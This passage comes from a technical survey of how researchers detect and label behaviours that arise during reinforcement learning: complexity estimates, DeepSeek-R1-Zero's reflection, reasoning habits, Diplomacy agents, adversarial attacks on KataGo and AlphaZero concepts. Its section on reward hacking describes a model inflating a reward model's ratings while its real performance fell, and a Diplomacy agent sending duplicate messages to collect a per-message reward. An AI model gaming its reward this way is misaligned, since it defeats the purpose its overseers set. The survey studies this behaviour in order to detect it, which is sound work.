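The order is as predicted, but complexity alone would be an unreliable label, because an estimate of 200 is about one and a half standard deviations from the mean of either later stage.

To get an estimate, a program starts from a checkpoint and disturbs its parameters in 6,000 small random steps. Two forces keep it from drifting away, one towards low regret and the other back to the starting point. The program does this five times and calculates

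λ̂ = 1,000 × (average regret along the way − regret at the start)

An estimate of 28 means that the disturbances lowered the agent's reward by 0.028 on average, and an estimate of 329 means that they lowered it by 0.329. Estimating the complexity of one checkpoint takes about five hours on a graphics card, compared with three hours to train an agent from start to finish.

The complexity estimate may rise partly for the trivial reason that an agent that already plays badly has less reward to lose. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that complexity is a linear function of regret (p ≈ 0.0001), but it could still depend on regret in other ways. In a more informative test, they repeated the estimates using only games with the cheese in the corner, where "corner via cheese" and "straight to the cheese" both have zero regret. The estimate still often spiked or changed direction when an agent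 moved from one strategy to the other, so it seems to reflect something besides regret. However, these estimates were much noisier, both within and between runs.

The overall size of the network's weights rose smoothly throughout training, so a method based on that number alone would probably have missed these stages.

Complexity also changed while the label stayed the same. During the second half of the "straight to the cheese" stage, the complexity estimates gradually fell, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the network came to represent the same behaviour more simply during training. If so, two checkpoints can have the same label and make nearly the same moves, yet the earlier one will play worse than the later one when their parameters are disturbed in the same way.

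### Whether a sharp onset lies in the agent or the measure

A behaviour can seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers count it. Suppose a strategy has several steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. If the steps are independent and each has the same chance of being right, the strategy's chance of success is that chance raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Five-step strategy succeeds | Twenty-step strategy succeeds |
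|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |

If an agent's success rate on each step rises steadily from 50% to 60%, its success rate on the five-step strategy rises by less than 5 percentage points. The same improvement from 80% to 90% raises it by 26 points. If the onset is the point at which the strategy succeeds half the time, the agent must get each step right 87% of the time for a five-step strategy and 97% of the time for a twenty-step one. This could explain some of the sharp onsets in earlier studies. For example, ramp use in hide-and-seek takes several steps, and the seekers may have been getting better at each one for millions of games before the whole sequence worked.

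This explanation does not work well for the mouse. A wrong step adds at most two steps to its route, which reduces its reward by at most about 4% at γ = 0.98, so gradual improvement should lower regret gradually. Instead, the exact regret stayed nearly level for long periods and then dropped. Elliott and colleagues report that the policy also remained stable for a long time before changing abruptly. They measured this with a distance between policies that is computed directly from the probabilities of single moves, without multiplying them. Both measures therefore show fast changes, even though neither depends on completing a sequence.

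The labels still depend on a threshold, and the researchers tested how much. Between thresholds of 0.08 and 0.16, the number of checkpoints from "corner via cheese" to "straight to the cheese" stayed within 25% of its value at 0.15. But the number from "up or left" to "corner via cheese" rose by up to 43% when they lowered the threshold to 0.085. Above 0.16, the program labelled checkpoints "corner via cheese" too early, because the threshold exceeded the distance between that class and "up or left". Below 0.05, it found no stages.

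If an agent jumped from one class to another in a single step, a moderate change in the threshold would not move the onset. The 43% shift suggests that the change to "corner via cheese" was partly gradual, although it was fast compared with the plateaus on either side. Checkpoints just before and after a stage boundary may therefore be quite similar, even if checkpoints from the middle of each stage differ.

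Even the probability of a single move can make steady change look sudden. A network gives each move a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two moves whose scores differ by x, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If x rises at a constant rate from −6 to 6, p stays below 12% for the first third of the time, climbs to 88% in the second third and changes little in the last. The change looks sudden if a researcher plots the probabilities, but not if they plot the scores. The probabilities matter more to a person watching the mouse, because they determine what it does.

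### Jumps in language models

Researchers have debated the same question about language models, which seemed to gain some abilities suddenly as they got larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the suddenness may come from all-or-nothing scoring. The share of exactly correct answers jumps, while the probability a model assigns to each correct piece of the answer rises smoothly. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes a similar point about grokking, which often looks less striking when researchers plot a continuous measure of error instead of accuracy.

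*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies the multiplication argument to reinforcement learning. Its experiments train language models only on single-operation problems and test them on problems that combine two to five operations. The paper argues that training makes the single operations more reliable until combining them becomes feasible, so the combined ability seems new even though its parts were already present. If this is right, a label for the combined ability would appear suddenly, while labels for the parts would not.

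Some jumps remain when researchers change the measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on multiple-choice exams using accuracy and two continuous measures. All three began to improve at about the same point, once the model's general prediction error had fallen far enough. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition with many seeds and found that the runs fell into two groups, one good and one bad. The two groups remained under a continuous score based on the worst error in each answer. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous statistics of the generated text, including word length and vocabulary, changed at the same time during training.

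By contrast, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis by Sun and Wang of two large sets of models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. They found none of the sharp jumps in performance that earlier work had reported on any of 12 benchmarks. But this analysis compares finished models with one another. If each model jumped at a different point in its own training, the trend across thousands of models could still be smooth.

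Averaging can hide jumps within one run too. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) groups training examples whose errors change together. Some of the groups improve sharply even though the average error falls smoothly. A researcher who looks only at averages can therefore make the opposite mistake of overlooking a real change. Elliott and colleagues published the curves of all 25 runs separately, which avoided averaging over agents that changed at different times.

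There are also known reasons to expect real plateaus in reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a language model to write programs and rewarded only those that passed every test. On problems where no attempt ever did, all attempts earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. Rewarding the share of tests passed got learning started, and after a switch back to the strict reward, the model solved nearly all of these problems. Unlike a threshold in the measure, a threshold in the reward can therefore hold up the learning itself.

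In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) derived mathematically when plateaus occur in a small network that learns by REINFORCE to carry out chains of operations. When the training problems include chains of gradually increasing length, success on shorter chains makes slightly longer ones learnable, and progress is smooth. When the lengths are far apart, the network masters one length, makes no visible progress for a long time and then improves suddenly. Experiments with multiplication problems of different sizes showed the same pattern.

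This explanation of plateaus does not require a Bayesian learner, but it does not apply directly to the mouse. Routes to the cheese come in every length from 1 to 20 steps, so there are no large gaps between lengths to cause plateaus. The mouse's plateaus seem more likely to come from the uneven placement of the cheese, which favours the corner.

Barez and colleagues note that an ability may appear abruptly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. They therefore consider tests of intermediate checkpoints limited evidence about how the finished model will behave.

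### From the Bayesian learner to actual training

The theory describes a learner that compares all parameter settings at once and uses every recorded game. REINFORCE keeps a single set of parameters, adjusts it slightly using the latest batch, and then discards the batch. It cannot switch to a distant solution just because that solution has become the better choice. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between the two kinds of learning is an open problem.

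The results match the direction of change that the theory predicts, but this is a weak test because other theories would predict the same direction. If better play requires more precisely tuned parameters, complexity will rise as regret falls, whether or not anything like a Bayesian comparison occurs. A stronger test would be to predict when a switch happens from the measured regret and complexity. The delay at higher values of α suggests that the present theory would not predict this timing well.

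The experiment also does not meet all the conditions of the theorem. The proof needs a network whose output varies smoothly with its parameters in a strict mathematical sense, but the agent's network uses a function with a kink at zero. The switching condition compares local minima of regret, which are solutions that no small change can improve, and "up or left" is not obviously one. On the top row, a mouse following this strategy wastes half its moves on the wall, and it would do better by going left slightly more often. Either the network cannot easily make this change, or training slows down around this strategy for a reason that the switching condition does not cover. The researchers suggest studying other flat regions of the regret landscape next.

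Finally, the theorem assumes that an optimal policy gets the best possible result practically every time. That holds on the grid, where a move always has the same effect. The theorem does not cover hide-and-seek or capture the flag, where the result also depends on other agents.

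## Labelled behaviours in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model's strategies appear in its writing and are harder to define exactly than the mouse's. Researchers identify them by counting telltale words, asking a second language model to judge each answer, or tracking features inside a network.

A language model starts reinforcement learning as a base model, rather than with random parameters like the game agents. The base model has already learned to continue enormous amounts of human text, in a stage called pretraining. That text includes people checking their sums and changing their minds, so when a model does more of this during reinforcement learning, training may have produced a new strategy or made an existing one more frequent.

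### Word counts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known claim of a new strategy comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025); *Nature* published a later version of the paper the same year. The company trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on mathematics, coding and logic problems, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to a set format, but not for any particular way of reasoning.

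For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compared the reward r of each answer with the others:

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. This comparison can therefore favour a way of reasoning only if some of the answers already use it.

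Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer. To see whether its reasoning had changed, the researchers asked three people to think of words that signal reflection. The final list had ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "but", "verify" and "check". The number of times the model used these words rose five- to sevenfold during training.

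The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI calls this an "aha moment" and concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages.

A change in the answer limit may also explain the timing. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (words or word fragments), and they attribute a jump in length and performance to this change. The spikes in "wait" began at about the same time. The model may have been learning to use the word anyway, or the extra room may have allowed long, hesitant answers to finish and earn reward. A second run with the original limit would help separate these explanations.

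The count of all ten words is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the answers were. An answer six times as long in the same style will contain about six times as many uses of "but" and "check". The description of the count doesn't mention any correction for length. A rate per thousand words would have shown whether the model reflected more often or just wrote more.

### Reflection before the training began

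In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions. They searched its answers for keywords and also used a language-model judge, checking each method against the other, and found a fair amount of self-reflection. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, the model stopped, wrote that it was overthinking the problem and started again.

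This result and the finding that "wait" was nearly absent early in training can both be true. The two teams used different questions and counted different things. A behaviour that occurs in a few percent of answers is easy to find in a sample of 500, but it would look close to zero on a plot scaled to its later frequency.

Liu and colleagues also gave the questions to the trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It reflected more often than the base model, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. This is only weak evidence that reflection is useless, because a model may reflect most on the questions that are hardest for it. But it shows that a rise in a model's use of reflective words is not enough to show that its reasoning has improved.

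They also found a reason for longer answers that has nothing to do with reflection. GRPO divides an answer's contribution to the update by its number of tokens, so each token gets a weight of about

A / (number of tokens)

Dividing by answer length gives a wrong answer with A = −1 a weight of −0.005 per token if it is 200 tokens long, and −0.0005 if it is 2,000 tokens long. Each token of the longer answer is discouraged only a tenth as much, so training favours longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones. When Liu and colleagues removed it, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers did not keep getting longer. The bias can't explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero became more accurate, but it makes answer length a poor way to track reflection.

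The starting point of a training curve depends partly on the researchers' choice of template, the standard text they normally wrap around each question to tell the model how to respond. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with no template, but 0.0% with DeepSeek's template. A run that starts with such an unsuitable template could show a large rise in ability, but part of that rise would only restore what the model could already do without the template.

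### Four habits and two base models

Word counts miss reflection that uses other words. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, instead had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, look for four habits in each answer:

| Habit | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Verification | Checking an intermediate result |
| Backtracking | Dropping an approach after finding an error |
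| Subgoal setting | Breaking the problem into smaller steps |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the desired result |

The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, one way to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The categories can overlap. A model that writes "32 is 8 × 4, so I need to make 8 from the other numbers" is both working backwards and setting a subgoal.

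Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps with the same method. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. From around step 30, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate as verification and backtracking became more common. Both behaviours remained rare in Llama's answers throughout training.

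Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen base model already showed all four habits much more often than Llama. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that this was why Qwen learned more. To test this, they first trained Llama on a small set of worked Countdown problems that displayed the habits, a step they call priming, and then ran reinforcement learning as before.

| Priming given to Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
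|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as the real examples | About 30–35% |
| Worked problems with the habits and correct answers | Comparable to Qwen |
| Worked problems with the habits and wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |

The placeholder text shows that Llama needed more than longer outputs, and the wrong answers show that it didn't need to see correct solutions. The examples may still have taught it something besides the four habits, such as how to lay out a calculation, because another language model wrote them and even a wrong solution contains many correct arithmetic steps.

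A further experiment addresses part of this objection. The researchers sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the habits, then had a language model rewrite both groups in the same format. They continued pretraining one copy of Llama on each group, using 8.3 million tokens per group. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the pages with the habits performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little.

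These interventions are stronger evidence than the curves for the habits, or than the similar timing of concepts and openings in chess, because the researchers changed the habits first and then saw a difference in what the model learned.

When the priming examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the examples paired it only with backtracking. How useful each was therefore seems to have depended on which other habits the model had.

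The labels also missed a change in how Qwen checked its results. Early in training, it wrote out its checks, for example that a product was too high. Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. It was still checking its results, but a judge labelling explicit verification would record a decline.

The choice of labels also depends on the task. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses GPT-4o as a judge to apply the same scheme to other base models, but it replaces backward chaining, which was not relevant to its problems, with enumeration (working through all the possible cases). The two studies' totals for "reasoning behaviours" are therefore not directly comparable.

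### New strategies and more frequent ones

Gandhi and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts. To judge whether a behaviour "emerged" in training, it is more useful to ask how likely it was beforehand than whether it was possible at all. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so almost any strategy is present in the base model in some sense. Similarly, a hide-and-seek agent that moves at random could build a fort by luck.

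Researchers usually estimate this by drawing many answers from the base model. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts is 96% for p = 5%, 47% for p = 1% and 6% for p = 0.1%. The base model may therefore be able to solve a problem even if it fails all 64 attempts. Training that raises p from 0.1% to 90% only amplifies an existing ability, but for anyone using the model, the ability is new.

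Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, applied this test to a small language model for mathematics. They found 29 grade-school problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right afterwards. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
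|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model could already solve all 29 problems, and a single random attempt succeeded almost a quarter of the time. Amplification is clearly the better description for these problems. But they were easy, and faulty reasoning can produce a correct number. The result does not rule out new solutions to harder problems or after longer training.

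Du and colleagues cite conflicting published findings on reinforcement learning. Some researchers report that it only makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce, or even narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Others find that it rewards correct reasoning, or that prolonged training widens that range. Differences in training length, problem difficulty and the number of attempts allowed may explain some of the disagreement.

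### One feature dictionary for every checkpoint

The same researchers examined the activations of another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at 13 checkpoints. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often describe a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

A separate dictionary for each checkpoint would number its features arbitrarily, so feature 500 at one checkpoint would have no relation to feature 500 at the next. Du and colleagues avoided this by pooling activations from the base model and all later checkpoints and fitting one dictionary to them. Because the pool includes late checkpoints, the dictionary can contain a feature that is absent at the start, which is impossible if researchers build it from the base model alone. They measured the change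 in each feature f as

Δ = (average activation at the last checkpoint) − (average activation in the base model)

The features changed gradually, and only about ten changed substantially. Those that became stronger corresponded to arithmetic signs, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. The changes were largest in the later layers.

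The measure could miss changes in features that matter only midway through the reasoning, because the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each problem, before the model began its answer.

To find out whether the features affected the model's answers, they added the directions of the strengthened ones to the base model's activations.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Answers in the required format |
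|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Base model with features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After short reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |
| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8% | 98.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the effect of the short training, but adding random directions did not. When the researchers ignored formatting and counted every correct answer, accuracy changed much less. Most of the early gain, which was more than threefold in the first column, therefore came from presenting answers in a form the grading program could read rather than from better mathematics.

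With the longer training, mathematical accuracy regardless of format also rose modestly, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues identified features for arithmetic reasoning whose removal made the model much worse at mathematics, but adding them to the base model recovered little of the gain. They suggest that reasoning depends on a process the model has to sustain throughout an answer, which a fixed addition to its activations cannot supply.

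### Labels for a whole Diplomacy run

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, negotiate by message and sometimes betray one another. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, labelled two runs that trained a large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, on Diplomacy. Only one run improved. Each run lasted 25 training steps, and together they produced 6,400 recorded games.

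The researchers generated labels in two ways:

1. **Features.** They ran the game records through a different language model that already had a dictionary of about 262,000 features, and looked for features whose activation rose or fell over training. A language model described each promising feature, rated how interesting it was and grouped similar ones into "meta-features".
2. **Summaries.** One language model summarised each game and then each training step. Another read these summaries and proposed ways in which the agent's behaviour had changed.

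Because the dictionary belongs to a different model, its features describe the text the agent wrote, not the agent's own activations. In this respect, the method is closer to clustering recorded games than to probing AlphaZero.

The summaries mostly produced broad labels, such as an increasing focus on attacking Germany, while the features picked out details that few people would have thought to list beforehand. One group of features captured the agent's habit of writing as Napoleon or another emperor, with royal titles. Two features in this group rose sharply at step 13. Counts of related keywords followed a similar pattern, so the dictionary was not the only evidence for the label.

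### Whether the labels helped anyone

Yan and colleagues tested the labels on people as well as on models, which is rare. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 labels without knowing where each came from. Three language models then guessed which of two short excerpts came later in training, when one was from the first five training steps and the other from the last five. They did this with and without a label such as "increases with training: imperial role-play".

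| Source of label | Developers found it helpful | Developers found it clear | Labels that significantly helped the model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 21% (3 of 14) |
| Meta-features | 85% | 83% | 90% (26 of 29) |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 45% (9 of 20) |

The developers liked the labels from summaries best, but those labels helped the model judges least, perhaps partly because a broad change in strategy is hard to see in a 250-token excerpt.

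The 90% figure for meta-features comes from a test that the choice of excerpts made easier. For a behaviour said to increase, the researchers picked a late excerpt that contained it and a random early one. If the behaviour really occurred in 5% of excerpts at both stages, a judge who believed the label and picked the excerpt with the behaviour would still be right about 97% of the time. The test therefore partly measures whether a judge can recognise the behaviour, not only whether it became more common. When the researchers drew both excerpts at random, the average benefit was similar, at about 7 or 8 percentage points. That similarity is reassuring about the average, but the benefit is much smaller than the gains of 34 to 53 points reported for the best meta-features.

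In a second study, 32 volunteers did the same task with 18 of the labels. Without a label, they were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Eight labels improved their accuracy and ten reduced it.

| Label | Source | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the map into "your area" and "my area" | Features | +52 |
| More focus on attacking Germany | Summaries | +41 |
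| Imperial role-play | Features | +35 |
| More deception | Summaries | −23 |
| Negotiating in foreign languages | Features | −28 |
| Less trouble with the order-submission tool | Summaries | −48 |

Seven of the 12 labels from features helped the volunteers, compared with one of the six from summaries. The figures for individual labels are rough because each had at most about 15 responses, but the volunteers plainly got much less from the labels than the developers' ratings suggest. The label for switching to foreign languages was among those that helped the model judges most, but it made the volunteers less accurate. Several of the excerpt pairs that the volunteers saw contained no foreign language. All three labels for problems that became rarer also reduced the volunteers' accuracy, perhaps because they looked for the named behaviour in the later excerpt.

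Yan and colleagues also used the labels as advice. When they added ten of the behaviours to the instructions of an untrained model playing France, its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They describe ten games with the advice and ten without, but their reported p-value of 0.006 fits 20 games in each group. With ten, the same averages and spreads would give a p-value slightly above 0.05, so the improvement is less certain than the reported value implies. The experiment also doesn't show which of the ten behaviours helped.

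The labels were more useful for explaining why one run had failed. The two runs earned similar reward until step 9, but a classifier based on 20 features could tell their games apart fairly well from step 6. Most of the difference came from one feature, correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, which only the successful agent learned. This gave the researchers a specific fault to look for, which they could not get from the reward curve. However, they found the signal after they knew how both runs had ended, and two runs are too few to show that it would work as a warning in a new run.

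### Labels for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. DeepSeek-AI noticed it by plotting a model's reward alongside its performance on programming problems. The reward, based on another network's rating of the model's helpfulness, kept rising while performance fell. The plot showed that something was wrong, but not what the model was doing to get higher ratings. In the final training of DeepSeek-R1, the company used such preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

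Labels for specific behaviours can fill in this detail. The Diplomacy agent earned a small reward, 0.02, for each message it sent during certain phases, to encourage negotiation. Yan and colleagues found a feature that tracked duplicate messages, which earned the agent this reward without any negotiation. While looking through examples, they noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. A second feature tracked these entries, and the two features were highly correlated over training. A simple text search confirmed both kinds of duplication.

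Yan and colleagues think the agent's rewarded habit of repeating messages spread to its diary entries. This is plausible because the agent writes both in much the same way, with the same parameters. Both habits could also come from a general tendency to repeat text. Training another agent without the reward for messages would test their explanation. If they are right, the duplicate diary entries should disappear.

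## Weaknesses and concepts that the labels did not cover

The Diplomacy researchers found the duplicate diary entries by chance. Researchers studying Go and chess have looked more deliberately for what a list of labels might leave out. One group trained opponents to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. Another searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that do not appear in human games.

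### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, so players have to judge which groups are safe. KataGo learns by self-play and combines a network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

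Their attacker is another program that plays by the normal rules. It can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to the weights. In training it always faces a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random parameters, so the researchers first matched it against early KataGo checkpoints and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

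The first attacker exploited a loophole by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

A new attacker, trained against the patched version of KataGo, exposed a more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

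The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the patch. A visit is roughly one simulated continuation in the search.

| KataGo's search, in visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Even so, search on this scale clearly does not remove the weakness.

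The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. No single scale of strength can therefore rank KataGo, amateurs and the attacker. KataGo's rating did not reveal its vulnerability to the attacker.

People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. The weakness is therefore easy to describe and exploit once someone has pointed it out, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo since 2019 had exploited it.

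### What the attack implies about labels

The attack on KataGo shows that great playing strength can hide a gap in a basic skill. It does not show that a particular set of labels failed, because nobody had first given KataGo a full set of concept tests and seen it pass.

A concept list for Go would probably have included the safety of groups. A probe for it might have scored well even if it failed on groups with an unusual shape, because the score is averaged over ordinary games. In chess, the probe for Stockfish's total score was similarly unreliable in positions with unfinished queen exchanges.

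How well the attack worked also depended on the checkpoint. Attackers that beat KataGo's latest network without search also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an earlier one. Attackers trained only against that earlier checkpoint did poorly against the two later ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that each checkpoint has its own vulnerabilities.

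The poor results against later checkpoints are weak evidence for this, since those attackers had not trained for long. The earliest checkpoint provides stronger evidence, because it was the weakest player of the three but resisted an attack that beat the strongest. It may have resisted because it judged rings correctly or because it did not build them. Giving every checkpoint the same threatened rings to defend, as in the behavioural tests for Hex, would show which explanation is right and when in training the misjudgement began.

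### Looking for the cause

Wang and colleagues looked for where the network goes wrong by comparing its activations on positions with a ring and nearly identical positions with the ring broken. In one published example, the positions differ by a single stone. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels (sets of activations covering the whole board) differed strongly in layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way.

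Researchers could examine these channels for the cause of the mistake, but this result does not prove that the channels cause it. Researchers could test this directly by editing the channels and checking whether KataGo then defends its ring. The result also suggests that a probe might distinguish rings from broken rings in a network that misjudges them.

KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness comes from the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points at each step, so it may have learned a local rule for safety that fails on large groups. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from its own games, and they estimated that it reached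 the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

The new program had the same weakness, so the weakness does not require a convolutional network. At 65,536 visits, the program lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an equally strong opponent that evaluates positions the same way may discourage exploration. This fits the idea of an autocurriculum. If both copies evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so neither learns to defend it. But the convolutional programs and the transformer all use both self-play and deep learning, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Attacking an equally strong program trained by another method would help to separate them.

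### Defences that passed the old test

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the program won all 50 test games against the original attacker at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network, and the retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

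Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of this defence and tried a defence of their own, in which attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. The table shows how well new attackers did against both defences.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
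| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

Rows with different search budgets are not directly comparable, but the last two show that the defence had some effect. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning when the defended KataGo searched more, at 4,096 visits. With the same number of visits, the undefended program had lost 97.3% of its games to the original attacker.

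In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The network's input marks moves that this rule forbids, so KataGo had the information needed to avoid this mistake. The attack does not involve a ring, so a researcher who had added "ring safety" to a list of labels in response to the first attack would still have missed this weakness.

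In the nine-round defence, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it had just trained on. The next attacker then found another kind of ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences barely matter to a human defender.

These defended networks would have scored nearly perfectly on a behavioural test made from the original attack, and a researcher might reasonably have labelled them "defends rings". The later attacks show that this label would have been true only of rings like those in the test. The forced positions in Hex have the same limitation.

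### Chess concepts without names

KataGo lacked a skill that amateurs have. An agent may also learn concepts that people do not know. The list of human concepts and the matrix factorisation that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero are not well suited to finding such concepts.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero without naming them first. *PNAS* published a later version in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. In this method, a concept is a list of weights, v, on the activations of one layer, and it should explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another:

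1. The researchers took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and picked positions from its games where they preferred different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. They ran the tree search on each position and recorded the best line of play, along with several worse lines that branched off at different moves.
3. They looked for the smallest weights that gave the best line a higher score than the worse ones at every step.

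In symbols, they minimised ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, subject to

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the best line and a worse line. The best line has to win by some margin, since a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy the condition. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.

To choose which layers to search, the researchers compared activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmaster games. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' in 7,857. In layer 23, which belongs to the part of the network that chooses moves, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. The extra directions could represent ideas absent from human games, but more varied activations do not necessarily mean more ideas. Lomasov and colleagues found human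 concepts harder to read in the deeper layers of a different chess network, which is another reason to search late layers.

### Teaching an earlier checkpoint

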